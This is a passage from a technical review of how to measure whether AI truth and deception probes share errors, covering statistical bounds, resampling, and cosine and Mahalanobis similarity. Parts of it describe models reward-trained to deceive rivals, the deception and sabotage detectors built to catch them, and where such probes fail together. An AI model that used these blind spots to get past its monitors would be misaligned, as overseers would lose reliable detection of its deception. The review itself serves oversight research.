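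How strongly a sample with no joint errors supports independence also depends on the level of dependence it is compared with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies tests that try to make AI models produce harmful output, and weighs a result by how probable it is under each of two hypotheses. For the two probes with 5% error, a sample of 400 statements has a 37% chance of containing no joint errors if phi is 0 and a 5% chance if phi is 0.1. Finding none therefore favours independence over a phi of 0.1 by a factor of about 7. The factor is only about 1.5 against a phi of 0.02, so the same result is weak evidence against slight dependence.

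An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using 95% bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, suppose one pair of probes makes no joint errors in 300 statements and another makes five in 1,200. The upper bounds are 1% and 0.9%, so comparing them favours the second pair, but only because it was tested on more statements.

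### Intervals for kappa and phi

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* shows how to put a confidence interval around kappa using the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. For a test of 400 statements, the researcher draws 400 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both probes' results with each statement. The researcher calculates kappa for this sample, repeats the process thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the values as the interval. The same procedure works for phi.

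That paper also offers a method for planning a test before collecting data. It repeatedly simulates two classifiers, one of which copies part of the other's record of right and wrong answers, to show how much the measured kappa differs from its true value. With a true kappa of 0.5, the intervals were still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

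A standard large-sample formula gives similar widths and shows how quickly the requirement grows. The next table assumes two equally accurate probes with a true kappa of 0.5.

| Accuracy of each probe | Statements for an interval 0.2 wide | Errors per probe in that set |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 380 | 96 |
| 90% | 800 | 80 |
| 95% | 1,520 | 76 |
| 99% | 7,280 | 73 |

The number of statements rises almost twentyfold, while the number of errors stays between about 70 and 100. So for a moderate kappa, a reasonable plan is to aim for roughly 100 errors from each probe and work out how many statements that requires. The two probes in the earlier example with 400 misconceptions made 60 and 50 errors, and their kappa of 0.47 has an interval from about 0.35 to 0.60.

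The bootstrap is also biased when accuracy is nearly perfect. Kappa drops to 0 in any resample that contains none of one classifier's errors but some of the other's. If a probe is wrong on three of 400 statements, about 5% of the resamples contain none of the three. These resamples pull the estimates below the true value, which makes the probes look more independent than they are. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* recommends at least 1,000 trials and accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. A researcher can lower a probe's accuracy by choosing harder statements, but the conclusion then applies only to statements of that kind.

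More generally, bootstrap intervals can be too narrow in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies and found that both bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In the extreme case of a test with no joint errors, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap interval for the joint error rate runs from 0 to 0.

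Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single proportion, such as the share of agreed answers that are right. Standard software provides it. In the earlier example, 320 of 350 agreed answers were right, which gives an interval from 88.0% to 93.9%. For statistics that use all four counts, they recommend a Bayesian method. For two probes, this method adds 1 to each count, draws many plausible sets of four proportions from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, and calculates the statistic from each set.

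Adding 1 to each count makes little difference when all the counts are large, but joint errors may be very rare. If two probes make one joint error in 400 statements, the method starts from 2 in 404, which nearly doubles the estimated rate. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with a smaller addition and report both results if they differ.

### Statements from the same family

All of these calculations assume independent statements, which members of the same family are not. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If n statements form families of m members each, and the joint-error records of two statements from the same family have a correlation of ρ, then

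effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 400 statements come in 40 families of 10, with a within-family correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 108 independent statements. If none of the 400 produced a joint error, the upper bound on the joint error rate would be roughly 2.8%, compared with 0.75% if all 400 were independent. This is an approximation, and Kaur cautions against putting an effective sample size into an exact confidence interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

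Writing more paraphrases of each misconception barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling each family from 10 to 20 statements raises it from 108 to 119, and no number of paraphrases of the same 40 misconceptions could raise it above 133. Doubling the number of families to 80, with 10 statements each, raises it to 216.

Real benchmarks show effects of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%, so a researcher has to measure the effect for each question set.

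#### Resampling whole families

Resampling whole families solves this problem, unlike the ordinary bootstrap, which also treats statements as independent. With 40 families, the researcher draws 40 with replacement, keeps every statement in each family drawn, adds up the four counts and recalculates phi. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the phi values form the interval. The researcher does not need to estimate the correlation within families, because the resampled families already reflect it.

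*GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for methods that correct standard errors for grouping, because these methods tend to underestimate the uncertainty with fewer. In small simulated tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues also found that Miller's correction gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate was reliable at every size they tried. An interval from 40 families is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, and one from 15 deserves little trust.

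If no family contains a joint error, resampling families gives an interval from 0 to 0, just as resampling statements does. A simple alternative is to count the families that contain a joint error. If none of 40 families does, the 95% upper bound on the share of families with a joint error is about 7%. This bound is weak, but it does not depend on how similar the statements within a family are.

### Showing that dependence is small

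A non-significant result from a chi-square test of independence can mean that any effect is negligible or that there are too few data to detect an important one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers often mistakenly conclude from such a result that two things are unrelated.

The table compares two hypothetical tests. In both, each probe is wrong on 10% of statements, and both probes are wrong on the same 2%. The table's upper limits come from a large-sample formula.

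| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 100 | 1,000 |
| Joint errors (expected under independence) | 2 (1) | 20 (10) |
| Phi | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Chi-square p-value | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| 95% upper limit for phi | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The small test does not reject independence, but it is compatible with a phi of up to 0.32. The large test decisively rejects independence and shows that phi is probably below 0.2. Someone who needed phi to be below 0.2 could rely on the large test, even though it found a significant correlation. Judging by the chi-square result alone would favour the small test and so reward collecting less data.

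*Testing for a lack of relationship among categorical variables* (Shishkina, Farmus and Cribbie, 2018) describes a procedure that avoids this problem. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest association that would matter, then calculates a 90% interval for Cramér's V, which in a two-by-two table is the absolute value of phi. If the upper end of the interval is below the chosen limit, the researcher concludes that the association is negligible. In the paper's invented example of 372 children, V for the association between sex and a high attention-deficit score was 0.011. The interval ran from 0 to 0.082, so its upper end was well below the limit of 0.3. The R function *neg.cat*, described in R Documentation, carries out this test.

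Truth probes need two changes to the procedure. First, only positive dependence is a concern, so the researcher can test against an upper limit alone, an option that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes for effects that matter in only one direction. Second, the upper limit has to allow for families. The steps are then:

1. Before looking at the probes' answers, choose the largest phi or joint error rate that the intended use can tolerate.
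2. Resample whole families and calculate the statistic each time.
3. Take the value that 95% of the results fall below. This is the upper limit.
4. If it is below the chosen value, conclude that the dependence is acceptably small for statements of this kind. Otherwise, the test has not shown that the probes are independent enough.

When there are few or no joint errors, the resampled limit is unreliable, and the exact bounds given earlier are safer. Those bounds apply if the test contains only one statement from each family.

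Choosing the limit matters more than any other step. Shishkina and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers would consider a correlation of 0.3 too large to ignore. The same phi does much more harm when probes are often wrong, so it is better to derive the limit from the share of wrong agreed answers a user could accept, as in the example with a limit of 1%, than to borrow a conventional value.

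Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, found that the smallest departure from independence that a test can rule out shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the limit takes about four times as many statements. Ostrovski also advises caution when a category is very rare. In simulations, some tests with a nominal 5% rate of wrongly finding approximate independence had actual rates of up to 13%, and the rate was well above 5% for tables with very rare combinations. Two accurate probes produce such tables because each is rarely wrong.

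### Adding statements that one probe gets wrong

If errors carry most of the information, filling the test set with statements that probe A is known to get wrong can work, but it changes some of the statistics. In the next invented example, a researcher keeps all 200 of A's errors from a set of 4,000 statements and a random fifth of the statements that A gets right.

| | Full set | Enriched set |
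|---|---|---|
| Statements | 4,000 | 960 |
| Both right | 3,640 | 728 |
| Only A wrong | 160 | 160 |
| Only B wrong | 160 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Odds ratio | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Phi | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Agreed answer right | 98.9% | 94.8% |

The odds ratio stays the same because the selection divides both counts for the statements A got right, "both right" and "only B wrong", by five, and the fives cancel. The chance that B is wrong when A is wrong also stays at 20%. Phi and kappa change because they depend on the error rates, and the selection has raised A's from 5% to 21%. The researcher can recover the original values by giving a weight of five to each statement that A got right, but only if they know the sampling fraction.

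The selection must depend only on whether A was right. If the researcher picks A's errors from a list of statements that many probes have misclassified, B will fail on an unusually large share of them, and even the odds ratio will be too high. Enrichment also doesn't help much with estimating how often A fails when B does, because the set contains only a fifth of the errors that B makes alone.

### Choosing the best of many pairs

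Ten probes form 45 pairs, and a researcher who measures them all may want to use the pair with the fewest joint errors. That pair's result will usually be too favourable, because the pair ranked first partly by luck.

Suppose every probe is wrong on 5% of statements and every pair has a phi of 0.1, so that joint errors are nearly three times as common as under independence. In a test of 400 statements, each pair has about a 5% chance of making no joint errors. On average, two or three of the 45 pairs will make none, even though all the pairs have the same underlying rate of joint errors.

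Rankings of this kind are often unreliable even with more data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* reanalysed a comparison of 52 vision models with people and found that every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In a second benchmark, any of the top ten models might have been the second best. The reanalysis still supported the first comparison's broad conclusion that people's errors resemble other people's errors more than they resemble the models'.

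The simplest solution is to divide the families into two groups, choose a pair using one group, and measure that pair's joint errors on the other. The estimate is fair because the second group wasn't used to choose the pair, but the interval is wider because that group is smaller than the full set.

A researcher who cannot spare the data can instead use a bound that holds for all 45 pairs at once. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 45 changes the 3 in the rule of three to 6.8. If the chosen pair made no joint errors on 1,200 independent statements, the upper bound would be 0.57% instead of 0.25%. The divisor has to count every pair the researcher examined, including pairs from earlier versions of the probes that were left out of the final comparison.

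## Comparing the probes' directions and scores

Counting joint errors takes many labelled statements, but two other comparisons need less data. A researcher can measure the angle between two probes' directions without running either probe, or correlate the probes' scores on every statement in a test set, not just the misclassified ones. Both measures are easy to misread, because probes with seemingly unrelated directions can give similar scores, and accurate probes can give similar scores without making the same errors.

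### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, although a right angle would be a coincidence in two or three dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this by treating one direction as the north pole of a sphere. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, where directions are nearly at right angles to the pole. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full distribution of these angles, which approaches a normal curve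 centred on 90 degrees.

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.011. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.022 and 0.022, which corresponds to an angle between 88.7 and 91.3 degrees. Even among ten random directions, the largest of the 45 pairwise cosines would usually be below 0.035.

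A cosine near zero therefore needs no special explanation. A cosine of 0.1 looks just as negligible but is nine standard deviations above chance, so the two directions almost certainly have something in common. They may still share little, because only 1% of one direction's squared length (0.1²) lies along the other.

For trained probes, 1/√d is only a rough baseline. If a fitting method confines the weights to the 100 or so dimensions in which the activations vary most, the chance level is closer to 1/√100, or 0.1. A researcher can get a better baseline by training probes on randomly shuffled labels and measuring the cosines between the probes' directions.

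### The Mahalanobis cosine as a correlation between scores

The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although activations hardly vary along most directions. Ying and colleagues estimate that the effective number of dimensions in their data is below 100, out of 8,192. Any weight a probe places on the remaining dimensions changes its angle to other probes but has little effect on its scores.

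The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this with Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations on a test set:

Mahalanobis cosine = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

This formula equals the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores. Probe A gives an activation h the score w_A · h + b_A, and probe B gives it w_B · h + b_B. The constants b_A and b_B do not affect covariance or variance, so over the test set the scores have covariance w_Aᵀ Σ w_B and variances w_Aᵀ Σ w_A and w_Bᵀ Σ w_B. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the formula. The equality is exact when Σ and the scores come from the same statements, and it requires neither labels nor normally distributed activations.

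The two cosines can be completely different. The next table shows two made-up pairs of directions in two dimensions. The dimensions are uncorrelated, and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second.

| Directions | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine (score correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (3, −1) | 0 | 0.95 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 0.98 | 0 |

The directions in the top row are at right angles, but both put some weight on the dimension that varies most, so the probes rank statements almost identically. In the bottom row, the directions are nearly the same, but they differ along the dimension that varies most.

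Researchers can run both probes on the test set and correlate the scores, without building a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers. A researcher who does use the matrix has to subtract the average activation first, because otherwise the result depends on that average. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows this problem in a related setting, where adding a constant to every activation ruined a comparison based on cosine similarity but did not change one based on Pearson correlation.

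The Mahalanobis cosine also has a higher chance level. For random directions, its standard deviation is roughly 1/√k, where k is an effective number of dimensions (the squared sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances). If k is 100, values of 0.1 or 0.2 can easily arise by chance. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) reports this effect in simulations with 500 dimensions, where a similar measure stayed close to its expected value when the data varied equally in all directions but ranged widely when a few directions held most of the variance.

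#### Probes from different layers

The angle between two probes' directions is meaningful only if the directions are in the same space. Layers 20 and 40 of a model may represent the same information along different directions, so a cosine between probes on those layers has no clear interpretation, even though it can be computed because the layers' vectors have the same number of dimensions. Vectors from two different models may not have the same number of dimensions.

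Comparing scores avoids the problem because every probe gives each statement a single number. The researcher runs both probes on the same statements and correlates the two lists of scores. This also works for nonlinear probes and for probes that use different tokens or prompts.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, uses the same property to combine probes from six layers. Each probe scores a transcript, a logistic function converts the score into a probability, and the detector averages the probabilities over the layers. The conversion compresses extreme scores, which changes the Pearson correlation between probes. It is best to correlate scores in the form that the final decision uses, and to check the result with a rank correlation, which the conversion does not affect.

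### How well similarity predicts transfer

Most evidence about these measures concerns transfer, or how well a probe trained on one kind of material works on another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is slightly different from judging whether a given statement is true.

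Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of directions in their main experiment, on Qwen 2.5 7B, had a cosine below 0.5, and described them as nearly orthogonal. The main exception was a pair of general-knowledge datasets. Their directions had a cosine above 0.7, and a probe trained on either dataset worked well on the other. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports lower cosines for three tasks in five models, mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31.

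These directions are far apart but can still be related. The Qwen activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the chance level for a cosine is about 0.017, and a cosine of 0.4 would be more than 20 times that. Even the largest value for Llama-3.1-8B in *Correctness Is a Direction*, 0.10, is about six times the chance level.

Azizian and colleagues give two further arguments that the tasks have separate geometries. They trained sparse probes, which use only a few dimensions, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of these dimensions. They also found that adding up the seven separately trained directions worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, and argued that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. Neither argument is conclusive. When several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe may use any of them, so two probes can use different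 dimensions and still give similar scores. Overlapping directions also don't always interfere, since two identical directions could be added without interference.

The cosine between two directions correlated at 0.59 with how well the probes transferred, so a linear fit accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues nevertheless treat the geometry as the cause of the poor transfer. Ying and colleagues think the correlation is modest because the ordinary cosine is a poor measure.

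Their own test used the AUROCs from their transfer experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. For each pair of domains, they compared the transferred probe's direction with that of a reference probe trained on the target domain. The Mahalanobis cosine, computed with the target domain's covariance, predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including one that transferred almost perfectly (from definitions to empirical facts) and one that transferred badly (from sycophantic lies to definitions, with an AUROC of 0.60).

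The ordinary cosine did better at ranking the pairs than at fitting a straight line. Its squared rank correlation with AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine. But on five kinds of simulated data, its R² ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, while the Mahalanobis cosine's R² was always at least 0.95.

In the follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the test to 24 datasets. They split each target dataset in half, estimated the covariance and the reference direction on one half, and measured AUROC on the other.

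| Model and material | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, classifying gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

These results come from a middle layer of each model. At three other layers of the 70B model, the R² of the Mahalanobis cosine was between 0.96 and 0.99. The high R² depended on using the full covariance matrix. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used only the variance of each dimension, the R² fell to 0.44 for truthfulness and 0.002 for general language tasks.

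### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also derived a formula that explains the result. It depends on how far apart a probe's scores place true and false statements. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let Σ_w be the within-class covariance, averaged over the classes. The separation of a probe with direction w is

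s = (w · δ) / √(wᵀ Σ_w w)

The distance s between the average scores of true and false statements is measured in within-class standard deviations. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

The direction with the largest possible separation is w* = Σ_w⁻¹δ, known as the Fisher direction. Its separation, z, is called the Fisher distance. To find the Mahalanobis cosine between w and w*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte split the full covariance into a part within the classes and a part between them. With equal numbers of true and false statements,

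Σ = Σ_w + ¼ δδᵀ

Now write v for wᵀ Σ_w w, the within-class variance of the probe's scores. Because Σ_w w* = δ and δ · w* = z², the three quantities in the Mahalanobis cosine are:

- covariance of the two probes' scores: s√v (1 + z²/4)
- variance of the probe's scores: v(1 + s²/4)
- variance of the reference scores: z²(1 + z²/4)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

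Mahalanobis cosine = (s/z) √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)]

As z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both this limit and the AUROC are S-shaped functions of s that flatten at high separations, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line. The table compares the AUROC with a straight line of slope 1/√π (about 0.56), the theoretical slope at the centre.

| Separation (s) | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
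|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With balanced classes, the limiting formula s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. If a reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically a copy of the labels, so correlating another probe's scores with them mostly measures how well that probe predicts the labels. The R² of 0.98 is therefore less surprising than it looks, because it relates two measures of a probe's accuracy, each computed on a different half of the data.

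#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes balanced classes, a reference close to the Fisher direction and, for the AUROC, normally distributed scores within each class. The normality assumption seems to matter least, since the relationship stayed nearly linear in simulations that broke it. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte identify four cases where a single straight line fits less well.

| Problem | What happens | Data | R² |
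|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance in place of full covariance | The cosine becomes s/z, so the line becomes a curve | Real | 0.83 |
| Difference-of-means reference | The reference is too far from the Fisher direction | Real | 0.79 |
| Small Fisher distance (0.1 to 2) | Each task has a line with a different slope | Simulated | 0.67 |
| Unbalanced classes (down to 0.4% in one class) | The line gets steeper as the imbalance grows | Simulated | 0.84 |

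The difference-of-means case matters because that method is popular for truth probes. None of the Fisher distances estimated from the real data were small. All were above 20, but these estimates are probably too high because they come from the same half of the data as the reference direction, and one of the datasets has only 371 samples in total. With fewer samples than dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any set of labels perfectly. True and false statements may overlap much more on misconceptions that the model gets wrong.

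The method also needs labelled data from the target domain to find the reference direction, so it can't predict a probe's accuracy on statements that nobody can label. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that future work could find the reference with an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search (CCS). But if CCS found a confounding feature instead of truth, the cosine would predict how well the other probe tracks that feature.

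### Why accurate probes have correlated scores

Correlating the scores of two existing probes requires no labels, but the result is not a reliable estimate of how often they err together. Accurate probes' scores correlate, as their answers do, simply because both probes track the truth. A derivation separates this truth signal from the remaining variation in the scores, which causes the errors.

Suppose that half of the test statements are true. Rescale each probe's scores so that their standard deviation within each class is 1, and let s_A and s_B be the two probes' separations. The within-class correlation, ρ, is the correlation between their scores among true statements only or among false statements only (assumed equal here). Each class average lies s_A/2 from probe A's overall average and s_B/2 from probe B's. The difference between the classes therefore adds s_A²/4 and s_B²/4 to the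 variances, and s_A s_B/4 to the covariance:

score correlation = (ρ + s_A s_B/4) / √[(1 + s_A²/4)(1 + s_B²/4)]

If both separations are 4, this simplifies to (ρ + 4)/5. Two such probes have a score correlation of 0.8 even when their within-class correlation is zero.

Converting ρ into a joint error rate requires assuming a shape for the distributions. Baek and colleagues analysed two linear classifiers on data whose classes are normal with equal covariances, and showed that the classifiers' agreement rate depends only on their accuracies and ρ. One part of their formula for the agreement rate is the joint error rate, which is the chance that two normal variables with correlation ρ both fall beyond the probes' thresholds. The next table applies this to the two probes with a separation of 4 and a threshold midway between the class averages, so that each is wrong on 2.3% of statements.

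| Within-class correlation | Score correlation | Both wrong | Error correlation (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.41% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.3% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 1 |

Joint errors are 44 times as common in the bottom row as in the top row, while the score correlation only rises from 0.8 to 1. Someone who saw a correlation of 0.8 might discard a pair of probes even though their errors are independent.

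The same score correlation can also occur when the probes' errors are strongly dependent. Two weak probes with a separation of 1 and a within-class correlation of 0.75 have a score correlation of 0.8. Each is wrong on 31% of statements, and the phi between their errors is 0.53. One therefore has to know how accurate the probes are to interpret a score correlation.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the mixed measure in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B using different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, each aimed at a type of deception such as forgery or evasion. They then correlated the probes' scores over all their evaluation samples, honest and deceptive together. Six of the probes had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, and Natarajan and colleagues concluded that these probes use a shared direction in the model.

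The formula gives a rough check on that conclusion. The best probe for each dataset had an average AUROC of 0.80, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.2. Two probes with that separation and no within-class correlation would have a score correlation of about 0.26. To reach 0.84, they would need a within-class correlation of about 0.78. The shared deception signal therefore can't explain most of the similarity. Pooling ten datasets might explain it, because any dataset on which both probes tend to give high scores raises the correlation, even within a class.

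### Measuring within-class correlation

The within-class correlation, calculated separately for true and false statements, is therefore the better measure of shared errors. Joint false positives depend on how the probes' scores vary together among false statements, and joint false negatives on how they vary together among true statements. Like the error counts, the correlation needs to be calculated separately for each confounding feature.

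This measure also needs labels, because sorting statements by the probes' own answers would put every joint error in the wrong class.

Correlating the probes' scores within a class is more precise than counting errors. With 200 independent true statements and a within-class correlation of zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.14, however few errors the probes make. If the statements come in families, the interval should again come from resampling whole families.

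Using the within-class covariance in the Mahalanobis cosine gives a version of this correlation that combines the two classes. That covariance was the wrong choice for predicting accuracy, but it is the right one for studying errors, because it excludes the truth signal. It also leads to a limit on how different two good probes can be. Within classes, a probe's correlation with the Fisher direction is s/z, its separation as a share of the best possible. If two linear probes on the same activations both reach 90% of the best separation, each has a correlation of 0.9 with the Fisher direction, and their correlation with each other must be at least

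0.9² − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62

So if both probes perform nearly as well as any linear probe can on those activations, changing the fitting method cannot make their scores independent within classes. This limit does not apply to a probe on another layer, though its scores may be correlated for other reasons.

Two probes can often make the same errors even when their within-class correlation is low or moderate, because a few statements may account for most of the joint errors. As a made-up example, suppose that two probes have a separation of 4 on ordinary statements, and that 10% of the false statements are popular falsehoods, which raise both probes' scores by 3 standard deviations. The scores for false statements otherwise vary independently. The within-class correlation among false statements is then 0.45. If the scores were normally distributed with the same error rates, that correlation would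 imply a phi of about 0.22, but the actual phi is 0.64 because each probe accepts 84% of the popular falsehoods.

If the test set contained no popular falsehoods, the within-class correlation would be zero, so the test needs the same held-out misconceptions used for the error counts. Plotting one probe's scores against the other's, separately for true and false statements, would show the popular falsehoods as a cluster that both probes score too highly.

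## Why different directions can still produce the same errors

Two probes can have directions at right angles and still be wrong on exactly the same statements. In a made-up example, each of two activation coordinates is 1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they don't, plus its own random noise. Most people believe half of the statements, and the popular view is wrong about one statement in ten.

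Probe A has the direction (1, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate, while Probe B has the direction (0, 1) and uses only the second. Each classifies a statement as true when its score is above zero. The cosine similarity of their directions is 0, but if the noise is slight, both probes give the popular answer every time and misclassify the same 10% of statements. The table shows what happens as the noise grows.

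| Standard deviation of the noise | Cosine | Score correlation | Each probe wrong | Both wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 22.7% | 9.3% | 0.24 |

The cosine is the same in every row because it depends only on the weights. The error correlation (phi) also depends on what the two coordinates share, which here is popular belief. The Mahalanobis cosine, which equals the score correlation, also reflects this shared signal.

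### From score correlation to joint errors

The signal in that example takes only two values. For scores that vary continuously, there is an exact formula in one useful case: a group of false statements on which each probe is wrong half of the time. Suppose that the two probes' scores on this group are jointly normal, with averages at the thresholds and a correlation of ρ. Then

joint error rate = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

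If X is probe A's rescaled score, probe B's rescaled score can be written as ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. On a plot of Y against X, the statements spread equally in all directions from the centre. Each probe is wrong on one side of a straight line through the centre, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). Both probes are wrong inside a wedge with an angle of π − arccos(ρ), which equals π/2 + arcsin(ρ). Dividing this angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

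With a correlation of 0.9, the joint error rate is about 43%, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Orthogonal directions can produce this correlation. If each coordinate is the sum of a shared signal of variance 9 and separate noise of variance 1, the scores along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 9/10.

These two probes would agree on 86% of the group, but their agreed answers would be right only half the time, no better than either probe alone.

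### Nearly parallel directions with different errors

The opposite can happen too. Take the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and suppose that the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the second has 1,000 times the variance of the first. The angle between the directions is only 11 degrees:

cosine similarity = (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.98

If the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the scores have a covariance of 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9, and each score has a variance of 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11:

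score correlation = −9 / 11 = −0.82

Both probes put small weights of opposite sign on the second coordinate, but that coordinate varies so much that it dominates both scores. On statements that each probe gets wrong half the time, the arcsine formula gives a joint error rate of about 10%. Discarding one of these probes as a near-duplicate would remove a useful check on the other.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports a less extreme case with real truth probes. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained one probe to predict the bit from conversations with allies, and another from conversations with both allies and rivals. With an ally, the true bit is always the same as the answer the task calls for, so the ally-only probe could have learned either one from its training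 labels.

The two probes differed on conversations with rivals. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the ally-only probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, and the other probe had 1.000. Yet in four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two final-layer directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, roughly thirty times the chance level for activations with a few thousand dimensions. The directions therefore had a lot in common, even though the probes could rank the same conversations in opposite orders.

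Neither the angle between two probes nor their equal accuracy on familiar material reliably predicted whether they would make the same errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained under different system prompts. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. In these experiments the prompt stated the bit, so a successful probe may have read a stored copy of it. This limits what the results show about truth in general, but not what they show about angles and accuracies.

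#### A proof that different features can have similar probes

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that an activation h is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature of the text:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i, and aᵢ is the vector that represents it. Only a few features are present in any one text. A probe vector bᵢ reads feature i if bᵢ · h is always close to zᵢ.

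Their Proposition 9 says that every probe can read its own feature accurately even if all the probe vectors point in almost the same direction. The proof starts with nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, one for each feature, and two extra vectors, a* and b*, which are nearly orthogonal to all the others and to each other. It then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*  and  bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

The activations contain the c vectors and a*, but almost nothing along b*. Each probe's b* part therefore makes it look like the others but barely affects its scores, while its cᵢ part picks out feature i.

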